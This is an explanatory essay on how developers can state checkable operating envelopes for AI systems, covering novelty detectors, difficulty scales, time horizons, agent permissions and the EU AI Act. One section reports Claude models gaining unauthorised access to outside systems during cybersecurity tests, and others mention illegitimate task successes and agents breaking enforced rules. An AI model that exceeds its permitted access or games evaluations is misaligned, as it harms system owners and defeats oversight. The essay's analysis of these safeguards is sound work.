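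Detectors often reduce the features to a single score, which loses information. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends a 2021 proof that if many different inputs share a score, there are other sets of inputs with exactly the same distribution of scores as the familiar ones. A detector that uses only the score can do no better than chance at telling these sets from the familiar inputs. If the score were average brightness, for example, pictures of grey carpet could have the same distribution of scores as pictures of runways. Adding more scores would rule out the carpet, but other unfamiliar inputs could still match.

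### Can any detector catch every novelty?

The developer has examples of familiar data but not of everything that might arrive later. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) examines when a detector of unfamiliar data can still be learned, meaning that its performance approaches the best possible as training data grows. It proves that in some settings no method can achieve this.

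They also note that some assumptions behind the impossibility proofs may not hold in practice, and they give conditions under which learning is possible. A developer who knows that unfamiliar inputs will differ clearly from familiar ones is in a much better position than one who must prepare for any input.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) calls the existing theory "highly pessimistic", given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. It relaxes the standard from uniform learnability, which requires one amount of data to be enough for every problem of a given kind, to non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount depend on the problem. Several negative results become positive under the weaker standard, but a developer has less to put in a declaration. If the amount of data needed depends on unknown features of the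 problem, the developer may not be able to tell when it has collected enough.

Monitors that keep learning during use face a further limit. Suppose a camera ages and its images slowly darken. A monitor that never adapts will refuse more and more good images, so the developer lets it update its idea of normal. But a run of dark images could also mean that the vehicle has entered a kind of tunnel it has never met. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that, without labels, ordinary drift and the arrival of outliers can produce identical data. If a monitor must keep false alarms to a share α despite drift, and outliers make up a share π of the inputs, the share of outliers that it can guarantee to catch is at most

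α / (π + α(1 − π))

With 5% false alarms and 10% outliers, that is about 34%. This is a worst case, and a monitor may do much better when outliers look nothing like drift. The developer could also pay people to label a sample of the inputs, which removes the need for the assumption behind the proof.

These proofs show that no familiarity monitor can be guaranteed to detect everything new. Such monitors can still be useful, and the one in the runway study caught every failure under heavy noise.

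### What the developer can promise

A developer can promise that a fixed rule decides which inputs are inside the envelope, and that the rule will wrongly refuse no more than a stated share of cases like those in the calibration data. The developer can also report how often the system failed on accepted cases in a separate test. For the runway system with its familiarity monitor, the declaration might read: "On 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways not used in training, the monitor refused 19.1%, and the system made errors on 19.9% of the rest." That is a poor result, but a critic could refute the declaration by repeating the test on new runways.

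The declaration should name the features the rule uses, where and when the developer collected the data, and any important conditions the data do not record. It should also warn that the failure rate may not hold where the mix of conditions is different.

The developer has to finalize the envelope before the test. DLR's method lets the developer label records as outside, and it cuts those records out of the envelope. If a developer added each failure to those records after the test, the system would never appear to have failed inside its envelope. Defining reduced visibility by its effect on Tesla's cameras has the same fault. Each new version of the envelope needs a new test, as each new version of the model does.

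Outsiders also need enough access to apply the rule. DLR has released its software, but a critic would also need the anchors, and many developers will not publish their training data. A sample of the data might be enough. With a very lenient threshold, regions drawn from 5,000 random records matched the known collision-avoidance envelope about as well as the region drawn from all 622,110.

Even with full access to the training data, a pilot can't read a list of 5,000 points and decide whether to take off. The region defined by the data should add reasons to refuse a case but never override a written limit, just as a sensor monitor should never override a rain limit.

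## Can rated scales stand in for a missing instrument?

A rated scale is an ordered set of levels that people or models assign by following written descriptions. Sailors used one to record the wind for more than a century before anyone standardised how to convert its levels into speeds, and researchers now rate tasks for language models in a similar way. A level can mark a boundary if raters agree on it and it predicts how well the system performs, but raters agree on some scales that don't predict performance.

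Naval officers once recorded the wind in their own words, so one officer's "stiff breeze" could be another's "soft breeze". In 1805 Francis Beaufort, a British officer, described 13 levels, from 0 to 12, by what the wind did to the sails of a frigate. At level 12, no canvas could withstand it. In 1916, as steam replaced sail, meteorologists rewrote the descriptions around the look of the sea, which does not depend on the ship. They later matched the levels to wind speed, in metres per second, with the formula

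v = 0.836 × B^1.5

where B is the level. Level 8, a gale, gives about 19 m/s. Level 4 gives 6.7 m/s, so doubling the level nearly triples the speed.

### Rating what a question demands

No instrument measures task difficulty either. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for rating what a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and its volume, which depends on how long a competent person needs to complete it.

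The Volume scale separates long questions from hard ones. If a model gets a simple sum right 98% of the time, it will get ten in a row right only 82% of the time, although the ten sums need no more arithmetic skill than one.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, and every level has a written description and three example questions. In one psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for working with quantities.

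The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales. That made 289,944 ratings, far too many for people to assign. They also had five people rate a sample to check whether humans understood the levels the same way.

### How much do raters agree?

For the five people, Zhou and colleagues report an agreement statistic called r_WG. In its usual form, it compares the spread of the ratings for one question with the spread that random guessing would produce:

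r_WG = 1 − s² / σ²

Here s² is the variance of the ratings, and σ² is the variance expected if raters picked every level equally often. For six levels, σ² is (6² − 1)/12, or 2.92. Full agreement gives 1, and ratings as scattered as random ones give 0.

Suppose five lawyers use a scale from 0 to 5 to rate how difficult three questions are for a legal chatbot:

| Question about | Ratings | Variance | r_WG |
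|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a shop licence | 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 0.2 | 0.93 |
| Answering an eviction notice | 3, 3, 4, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Inheriting a house abroad | 1, 4, 2, 5, 3 | 2.5 | 0.14 |

Agreement among the five people in the study averaged 0.83 across the 18 scales, with a range from 0.70 to 0.91. Researchers usually treat 0.7 as good, but agreement that is good enough for research can still leave disputes at a boundary. Agreement on the eviction question is also 0.83, yet if the developer had set the boundary at level 3, one lawyer in five would have put that question outside the envelope.

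r_WG can also be high when the scale does not distinguish between questions. If all five lawyers gave every question a 3, it would be a perfect 1. A rank correlation avoids this problem because it measures whether two raters put the questions in the same order. After the five lawyers had discussed their ratings and reached a consensus, the researchers compared it with GPT-4o's ratings and found an average agreement of 0.86. They call this figure r_WG in one passage and a rank correlation in another. A rank correlation of 0.86 would be stronger evidence that people and GPT-4o use the levels alike.

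### A scale can be reliable and useless

Raters can agree perfectly about something that has no effect on the system. Suppose the lawyers rate how much legal vocabulary each question contains, and always give the same answer. The chatbot then answers 1,000 questions:

| Legal vocabulary | Questions | Correct answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| A lot | 400 | 360 | 90% |

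If the developer excludes questions with a lot of legal vocabulary, the chatbot must refuse 400 questions and will fail on the rest as often as before. Anyone could check this limit, but it would not make the chatbot safer. The developer can discover that only by comparing the levels of legal vocabulary with the chatbot's results.

### From levels to predictions

Zhou and colleagues made this comparison for 15 language models. To isolate one demand, they counted only the questions at each level on which no other demand was higher. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rates and defined each model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

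For knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3. It answered 62% of the 3,785 relevant questions correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, that average would fall below 40%, but the curve of success rate by level would stay the same, and so would the ability score. The curve is therefore more useful in a declaration than an average score.

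The researchers next tested whether the ratings could predict success on individual questions. They scored the predictions by the chance that a question the model got right received a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On tasks they had held back, predictions from the ratings averaged 0.81, and a language model they had trained to predict success from the questions' text scored 0.79.

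That is a narrow lead, but the ratings have the advantage of being readable by people. When the researchers held back whole benchmarks (collections of test questions), the ratings' score fell to 0.75 and the alternatives fell much further. The predicted probabilities were also quite accurate, with an average error of about four percentage points.

GPT-4o rated the questions and was also the most predictable of the 15 models. This is probably not because it rated questions by how hard it found them itself, since it was still the most predictable model under two methods that did not use its ratings.

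The evidence is weakest for strong models. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and predictions for reasoning models like o1 worsened most on new benchmarks. The researchers blame a shortage of very difficult questions. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the shortage will be worse for them unless someone writes harder questions.

*Scales++* (2025) reuses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions. It also takes its ratings from GPT-4o, so it does not show whether a different rater would assign the same levels.

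### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a single scale that looks more like an ordinary measurement: the time a skilled person needs to finish a task. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI agent on the tasks and fits a curve of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. This length reflects the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

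METR put the horizon at about 12 hours for the best public models in early 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

A horizon of 12 hours does not mean that a user can hand over a 12-hour job with confidence. Metavert gives the matching 80% horizon as only about 1.5 hours. If success follows METR's type of curve and passes through both points, the chance of success on a task of t hours is

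P = 1 / (1 + (t/12)^(2/3))

A developer who wants to promise a higher success rate would have to accept much shorter tasks:

| Predicted success rate | Human time for the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 44 seconds |

Only the first two rows come from METR's estimates. METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

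Even these percentages describe a collection of tasks and don't give the chance of success on any one of them. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again doesn't help a user whose task is one it always fails, and the user can't tell from a task's length which group it is in.

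### Is human time a good enough predictor?

Two people with stopwatches will agree on roughly how long a task took, but that time is an uneven guide to how hard the task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Going from 30 minutes to five hours therefore raises difficulty much more than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. In the table above, the rows for 90% and 95% fall in the flat range, so a developer should not rely on them without testing.

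The times for long tasks are also uncertain. People had timed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, and METR estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 12 hours could then be from about 5 to 28 hours. The rate of growth, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Human time is therefore better for tracking progress than for locating the edge of one model's envelope.

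Some of the recorded successes are doubtful too. METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert.

### Messy tasks

The kind of task may matter as much as its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's coding agents perform on its researchers' own work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but on only a quarter of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Differences in length could explain some of that gap, but a declaration that gave only a time limit would not show it.

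Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI time horizons on real company work are far shorter than the well-known estimates. At 80% success, Naam puts the METR-style estimate at 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the METR-style figures from the models' scores on other benchmarks. Horizons on real work are probably shorter, though, since OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

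METR's explanation is that its tasks are "clean", meaning that they are self-contained and a computer can check the result, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and much worse when someone judged their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

A developer could make messiness a condition by asking four yes-or-no questions about each task. Does the agent need information that nobody has written down? Can other people change the files while it works? Is any step impossible to undo? Does a person have to judge the result? The number of yes answers is the task's messiness level, from 0 to 4, and a declaration might cover "tasks of up to one hour with a messiness of no more than 1". Raters would probably agree more often on these questions than on overall messiness. The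 developer would still have to show that the agent succeeds less often as the level rises, and check whether one question, such as the one about undoing steps, matters more than the others.

On the messiest tasks, performance also has to be rated on a scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America describes one new task, in which models designed tests of AI systems and METR's staff scored them. The staff considered none of the designs useful, yet they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These judgments can both be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful, but an outsider would need a written description of the bar to know whether it can.

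### Can a level serve as a boundary?

A developer who uses rated demands needs a separate limit for each demand that matters. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, facing a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5, but the system will probably fail because the second demand, 4, exceeds its ability of 2. The limits should also be well below the measured abilities, because the system fails half the time when a demand equals its ability. A level is useful in a declaration only if it comes with a stated performance, as in the runway condition code.

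The written levels describe the question, so they can stay the same when the model changes. The developer runs the new version on the same rated questions and publishes a new curve. The developer would have to do this often, since a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. An old boundary will usually become too narrow, but an update can also weaken a model in some area, and the old boundary would then be too wide there.

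Some levels drift even if nobody rewrites them. A question that was unusual when a rater saw it becomes common once people post it online, and the human time for a task may fall as professionals start to use AI tools. Scales can also lack tasks hard enough to show a system's limits. METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June and could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do. A declaration based on those tasks could show where Mythos 5 had succeeded but not where its envelope ended.

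Zhou and colleagues value model ratings because they are reproducible, and also expect them to improve as models do. A developer cannot have both in the same declaration, because a better rater will move some questions across the envelope's boundary. The declaration should therefore name the exact model and instructions used for rating, and the developer should keep a set of questions whose levels people have agreed on, to test any replacement. The rater and the system may also make the same mistake, which is harder to notice. If a legal question contains a trap that both models miss, the rater will rate it as easy, and the system will answer it confidently and wrongly inside its envelope.

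When raters disagree about whether test questions fall within the operating envelope, the way those questions are counted can decide whether the developer's claim holds, so the developer should set a rule for them before the test. It could declare that a question is outside the envelope if even one rater puts it above the limit. If raters disagree about 100 test questions and a legal chatbot fails on 30 of them, this rule keeps the 30 failures out of the claimed failure rate. But the chatbot must then refuse all 100 questions, including the 70 it would have answered correctly.

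### Rating a user's distress

The written descriptions of a scale's levels can also depend on where the raters live. On land, the Beaufort scale describes level 6 by large branches in motion and umbrellas that are hard to use, which is little help in a desert. A desert observer would see that the description doesn't fit because there are no trees, but someone who applies a distress scale to an unfamiliar culture may not notice a poor fit.

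Suppose a chatbot is meant to hand users over to a person when their distress reaches level 3 on a rating scale, defined as "says that they feel hopeless or cannot cope". Some users would say this openly, but others who are equally distressed might mention only headaches and poor sleep, or apologise for being a nuisance. The developer tests the scale on 100 seriously distressed users from each of two countries. Raters put 80 of the first group at level 3 or above but only 50 of the second, so the same boundary misses 20% of seriously distressed users in one country and 50% in the other.

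High agreement would not reveal the problem, because all the raters could follow the same description and give the same apologetic message a 1. Translating the scale would not fix it, because the description would still depend on words that the second group rarely uses. Raters from that country might notice what others miss, but they could also share a local habit of playing distress down.

The developer needs a check that does not depend on the scale. For example, clinicians who know the culture could interview and assess a sample of users without seeing the ratings. The developer could then write separate descriptions for each country and set each boundary so that it misses the same small share of distressed users. Until it has done this for a country, the declaration should not cover detecting distress there.

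## What can a developer write down for a general-purpose model or agent?

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list the conditions of every task that users will set, but it can write declarations for individual uses. For an agent, which acts through software tools such as a booking program, the developer can also list permitted and prohibited actions. Software can enforce much of that list, whatever the user asks for. Conditions in a person or the surroundings, such as a user's distress, are harder to handle, and the effect of some will remain unknown.

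### Too many tasks for one list

A shuttle bus does one job, and its designers know that it will drive through rain, darkness and junctions. People use the same chatbot to check a contract, plan a meal and talk about a bereavement. Which country's law applies matters for the contract but not for the meal, and the user's distress matters most in the conversation about bereavement.

An agent's surroundings also depend on what the agent does, because it chooses which files to open and which websites to search. And someone may give it new tools after the developer has finished testing.

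Researchers who test agents face the same difficulty. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety. None of the 55 for general-purpose agents had rules that covered all of an agent's tasks and that someone could verify from its actions. Five of the 25 for agents with a narrow job, such as changing airline bookings, had such rules. In 49 of the 80, the designers gave no rules and relied on what they considered common sense.

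### One assessment for each use

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the operational design domain (ODD) from road vehicles to AI systems in general. Auditors were assessing the general properties of models without asking where anyone would use them, and a model with endless uses has endless risks. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular requirements, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore wanted a separate risk assessment for each intended use, organised under five categories:

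- the application, such as health, law or finance;
- the people involved, including users, supervisors and those whose data trained the model;
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data or the user interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability, language and race;
- the assets at stake, such as data, money and staff.

Assessors ask what could go wrong in each combination. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier. The application is health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that the training images include too few people with darker skin, so the classifier may miss their cancers.

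Assessors can apply these categories without measuring anything, because two of them will usually agree that a skin cancer classifier belongs under health. The categories help people find hazards, but they don't specify operating limits. To set a limit for the classifier, its developer would still need a skin tone scale and an error rate for each level.

Khlaaf also left the likelihood of each hazard out of scope, as an unsolved problem. One example shows how much uncertainty this leaves. It rates a hazard as "occasional", meaning a probability between one in 1,000 and one in ten. Over 10,000 uses, that could mean anywhere from 10 to 1,000 harmful events.

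Three proposals from 2026 also tie each claim to a particular use, but they pay more attention to what the system may do.

### Permissions, domains and safety properties

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an "agent operational envelope" with five parts. They illustrate it with an agent that checks a financial company's transactions:

| Part | Example |
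|---|---|
| Permissions | May flag a transaction, file two kinds of official report and escalate a case; may not approve a loan or execute a trade |
| Domains | Money laundering, identity checks and sanctions |
| Safety properties | Never tells customers that the company has reported them as suspicious |
| Governance constraints | Named US financial regulations |
| Autonomy level | Acts alone within its bounds and escalates when uncertain |

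The agent complies only if every step in its log satisfies the first four parts, so a single bad step refutes the claim. Bad steps are easier to identify for some parts than for others. A company can prevent the agent from approving loans by not giving it a tool for that, but a leak is harder to prevent because the agent could hint at a report in an ordinary sentence. Nobody can check whether the agent "escalates when uncertain" until someone defines uncertainty.

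Formal notation does not guarantee a checkable rule either. Tuan and Sanyal translate one legal duty into a logical rule that whenever an amount exceeds $10,000, the agent eventually files a report. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so no log, however long, could show that the agent had broken the rule. Adding "within 15 days" would make the rule checkable.

Under the proposal, each agent would be tested on many scenarios and issued a certificate. An agent that passes at least 95% would be approved, one that passes 80% to 95% would need a person's approval, and software would block the rest. These thresholds conflict with the safety properties, one of which is that an agent must never warn suspects. An agent could warn suspects in four of 100 scenarios, pass the other 96 and still be approved.

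The blocking software is only a design so far, but Tuan and Sanyal have tested their method of writing scenarios, in which a language model works from a structured description of an industry's rules. They compared it with three other ways of prompting the model, using 125 legal requirements from finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. The structured method produced scenarios for 48% of the requirements, compared with 45% for a prompt with unstructured extracts from the same description, 41% for a plain prompt, and 33% for inventing different kinds of user. Only the difference between 48% and 33% was statistically reliable.

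The method was no better than the others at exposing 25 planted faults. No agent reached the 95% pass mark, and the scenarios fell far short of the 95% coverage that the certificate would require. Tuan also founded the company whose platform the study evaluates, though the paper reports the unfavourable results in full. The pilot shows that one way of writing tests beats one common alternative, but not that agents with a written envelope cause fewer failures.

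A case from a Vietnamese bank suggests that such an envelope can miss a condition as specific as how a name is spelled. An agent that screened new customers handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The agent was doing a permitted task in a permitted domain.

### Fifty-two uses in finance

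Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller format in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft standard for financial companies. Each company would declare four things about an agent: how much it does alone, its ODD, its permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls around it. The standard sorts actions into 12 classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo, from reading a file to moving money and creating further agents.

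There is no complete list of ODDs. Hsu and colleagues name 52 candidate uses, from complaint handling to margin calls, and expect more. Each use varies with the customers, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences of failure and the jurisdiction. With only three levels for each of the first three factors, and five jurisdictions, the 52 uses become 52 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 7,020 ODDs. Companies would therefore write ODDs one at a time, as they need them.

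In one worked example, an agent investigates alerts about possible money laundering. It may read records, analyse them, draft a report and recommend a decision, but it may not close a case or contact a customer. Its domain includes customers who split deposits to avoid reporting rules, but excludes terrorist financing and complex networks of shell companies.

The exclusion is hard to apply because the investigation may be needed to find out whether a case involves terrorist financing. An agent could do most of the work before anyone knew the case was outside its envelope. The company could instead define the domain by the rule that triggered the alert, which the agent can read at the start. Hsu and colleagues require the agent to recognise when it has left its domain, at a rate above a "mandatory threshold", but their example gives no figure for that threshold.

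Hsu and colleagues are more precise about human approval. Many companies say that a person approves each important action, but a reviewer who sees hundreds of good proposals may start to approve everything. Hsu and colleagues would check how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Testers would also slip in harmless but wrong proposals, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. Approval is a real control if reviewers catch 36 of 40, but if they catch only 12, the agent is in practice working alone, whatever its settings, and the company must declare the higher level of autonomy. The pass mark is still undecided.

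Every declaration also has "floors", conditions that the agent must meet however well it does on average. In the money-laundering example, one floor is that the agent never invents a fact in a draft report. This floor avoids the problem with a 95% pass mark, but a test can only show that the agent invented nothing in the cases tested.

A company can support its declaration with its own documents, its own tests or tests by an independent assessor. The overall grade is the lowest that any of the four parts earns, so strong evidence about permissions cannot make up for weak evidence about the domain. The example declarations expire after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change.

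Hsu and colleagues also address companies whose staff build agents faster than anyone can assess them. At the bank BNY, for example, 20,000 employees are building agents on one platform. Under their proposal, the platform's owner would declare a ceiling on what the agents can do, such as "no agent built here can move money". One counterexample would refute it. This is probably the closest a developer can come to declaring an operating envelope for a general-purpose system, because the ceiling holds whatever the task is. However, it doesn't cover how well the agents work.

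Nobody has tried the format on real agents yet, so it is unknown whether different raters would agree. In the first planned trial, two companies would each describe the same agent and compare the results. Hsu and colleagues also say it is still an open question which of the measures predict real incidents.

### A role in a military mission

Armed forces want agents that help commanders follow events and plan operations. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* and concluded that these practices do not support broad claims about how such an agent will behave. They consider narrower claims possible if testing methods mature. The first is a "bounded mission envelope", which means trusting the agent only in a stated role, such as advising or planning, and under stated assumptions.

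Testers would sample scenarios from the declared envelope, as they do for automated driving. Richard and colleagues see two obstacles to this in military use. First, designers cannot list the situations of a military operation in advance the way they can list road types, speeds and weather. Second, an opponent will search for the agent's weak point, a threat that driving conditions such as fog don't pose to a car's cameras.

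An agent that keeps information from earlier work may behave differently a week after its test, even if nobody has updated it. Richard and colleagues therefore want test results to have an expiry date, and they want a named person or body to be responsible for whatever remains uncertain.

They have not tried out the envelope. They suggest that future work adapt the kind of scenario generation that Tuan and Sanyal tested. That method missed about half of the requirements in civilian industries, where the rules are at least written down.

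| | Tuan and Sanyal | Hsu and colleagues | Richard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software can enforce | Permitted actions | Permitted actions, spending caps and access to data | Rules that apply before a high-consequence action |
| Tests can check | Safety properties and compliance with regulations | Floors, recognition of the domain's edge, and quality of human approval | Soundness of each step, and variation between repeated runs |
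| Still only words | "Uncertain" | The edge of the domain, until someone sets the threshold | The assumptions about the mission |
| Evidence so far | A pilot of the test-writing method | None from real agents | A review of existing practice |

### How much can software enforce?

Enforced rules are the part of these proposals with the best evidence. After their review, Hong and colleagues found that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of 126 rules (74%) for an airline booking agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Code could enforce 82% of the rules for the airline agent and 94% for the in-car assistant, but 60% for the medical assistant, whose rules language models had written for the study.

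The remaining rules covered tone (such as staying neutral), not making things up, following steps in a set order, and using common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it", and code cannot reliably judge what counts as asking.

A developer can often replace such a rule with a cruder one that code can apply. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer replies with the exact word "compensation". Anyone could check that limit, but a customer who wrote "I want my money back" would get nothing. The developer has to decide whether those refusals are worse than the occasional wrong payment.

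Written instructions alone did not reliably prevent violations. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the airline's rules in its instructions and still broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% of tasks. Across all the tests, this rate ranged from 20% to 78% and was highest when simulated users tried to provoke a violation. With the checks in place, the rate was zero because the code blocked every action that would have broken an enforceable rule. Newer models would probably break fewer rules, but a developer could not promise zero violations without the checks.

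The checks did not make the agents less useful. The in-car assistant completed 72% of its tasks with them and 59% without, while the airline agent's rate hardly changed (70% and 68%, respectively). When code blocked an action, the agent received an error message explaining why and could try something else.

These results support enforcing permissions wherever possible, but they don't help with conditions that make a permitted action a mistake. For example, code can ensure that a medical AI assistant opens only one patient's record, but it can't ensure that the assistant understands the record.

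### A distressed user in a long conversation

A chatbot that gives advice may take no action that code could block. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress work better in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The chatbot might suggest a crisis line at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

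This admission was useful because OpenAI identified a condition and the direction of its effect. But OpenAI did not say at what length the risk rises or by how much, so neither users nor companies building on the model could act on it.

OpenAI has since reported, according to The Decoder, that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases where the user might harm others. It gave no starting rates, so readers cannot calculate how often the model now responds safely. A relative gain of 50% would raise a starting rate of 60% to 90%, but would raise a starting rate of 40% to only 60%. OpenAI also did not define "long".

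A developer could separate the two conditions. Software can count messages, and trained raters can judge distress with written levels like those used for a task's difficulty. A checkable version might read:

"We tested 600 scripted conversations of up to 100 messages in which the user showed distress at level 3 or above. In at least 95% of them, the assistant gave the response that clinicians had specified. We do not know how it performs in longer conversations."

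The number of messages is only a proxy, since a message can be one word or a full page. The developer should test whether word count predicts failures better.

After 100 messages, the assistant could by default show the user how to reach a person and continue from a short summary of the conversation that keeps any earlier warning signs. It should not refuse to continue, because abandoning a distressed person could do harm. OpenAI has built a related feature, brief "safety summaries" that carry such signs from one conversation to another. OpenAI also announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models.

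The default should apply to every conversation that passes 100 messages, not just those in which software has detected distress. Undetected distress is one of the failures it has to guard against, and a message counter works even when no one has noticed a problem.

### When a test environment is not isolated

Developers test some risky abilities in computing environments they assume are disconnected from the internet. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but in each case a configuration error had left the connection open.

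Isolation was one of the conditions for running the tests safely, and nobody had confirmed it. It was also hard to check afterwards. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a set of runs that had also been online, including one of the four incidents. A second search, of about 481 million records, found no others as serious.

Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. The tests relied on a false statement about the environment. That error does not excuse the models, but Anthropic thinks it may have led Claude to doubt that what it found was real.

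Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes practices the company now asks its testing partners to follow. They must verify isolation before every evaluation and monitor each run so that they can stop it. They should also phrase limits to the model as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if a misconfigured network gives the model internet access, which would make the statement of fact false.

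A reader of the test report, on the other hand, needs a factual claim and a way to check it. "The environment was isolated" could become:

"The network blocks all outside connections except the one to the model. A program inside the environment tries to reach 20 outside addresses before each run and every five minutes during it. If any attempt succeeds, or the program stops reporting, the run ends and a person investigates. Assessors can read the log of attempts."

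An assessor could repeat the check, and one successful attempt would refute the claim, although twenty failed attempts do not prove that every route is closed. The wording also covers cases where nobody knows whether the environment is isolated, because the run ends if the monitor goes silent.

### What does the law require?

Many duties in the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, depend on a system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider (usually the developer) intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documents and advertising all help define this purpose, so a company that advertises a broader use than its manual describes may be held responsible for that broader use.

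The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Their providers must supply instructions for use that state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

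The Act therefore requires metrics for performance but not for the conditions that affect it. A provider could report 94% accuracy and add that this "may be lower for unusual applications" without defining "unusual", although a regulator could object that the instructions must be clear and complete. The provider also chooses many of the terms, as British shipowners chose the height of their load line in 1876. Hsu and colleagues similarly criticize the Act for requiring human oversight without defining levels of autonomy.

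Under the Act as passed, most high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the latest consolidated text may give different dates.

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document a model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, and tell companies that build on it about its capabilities and limitations. A company that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can become the provider of a high-risk system. The heavier duties begin when someone chooses a use, which resembles Khlaaf's principle.

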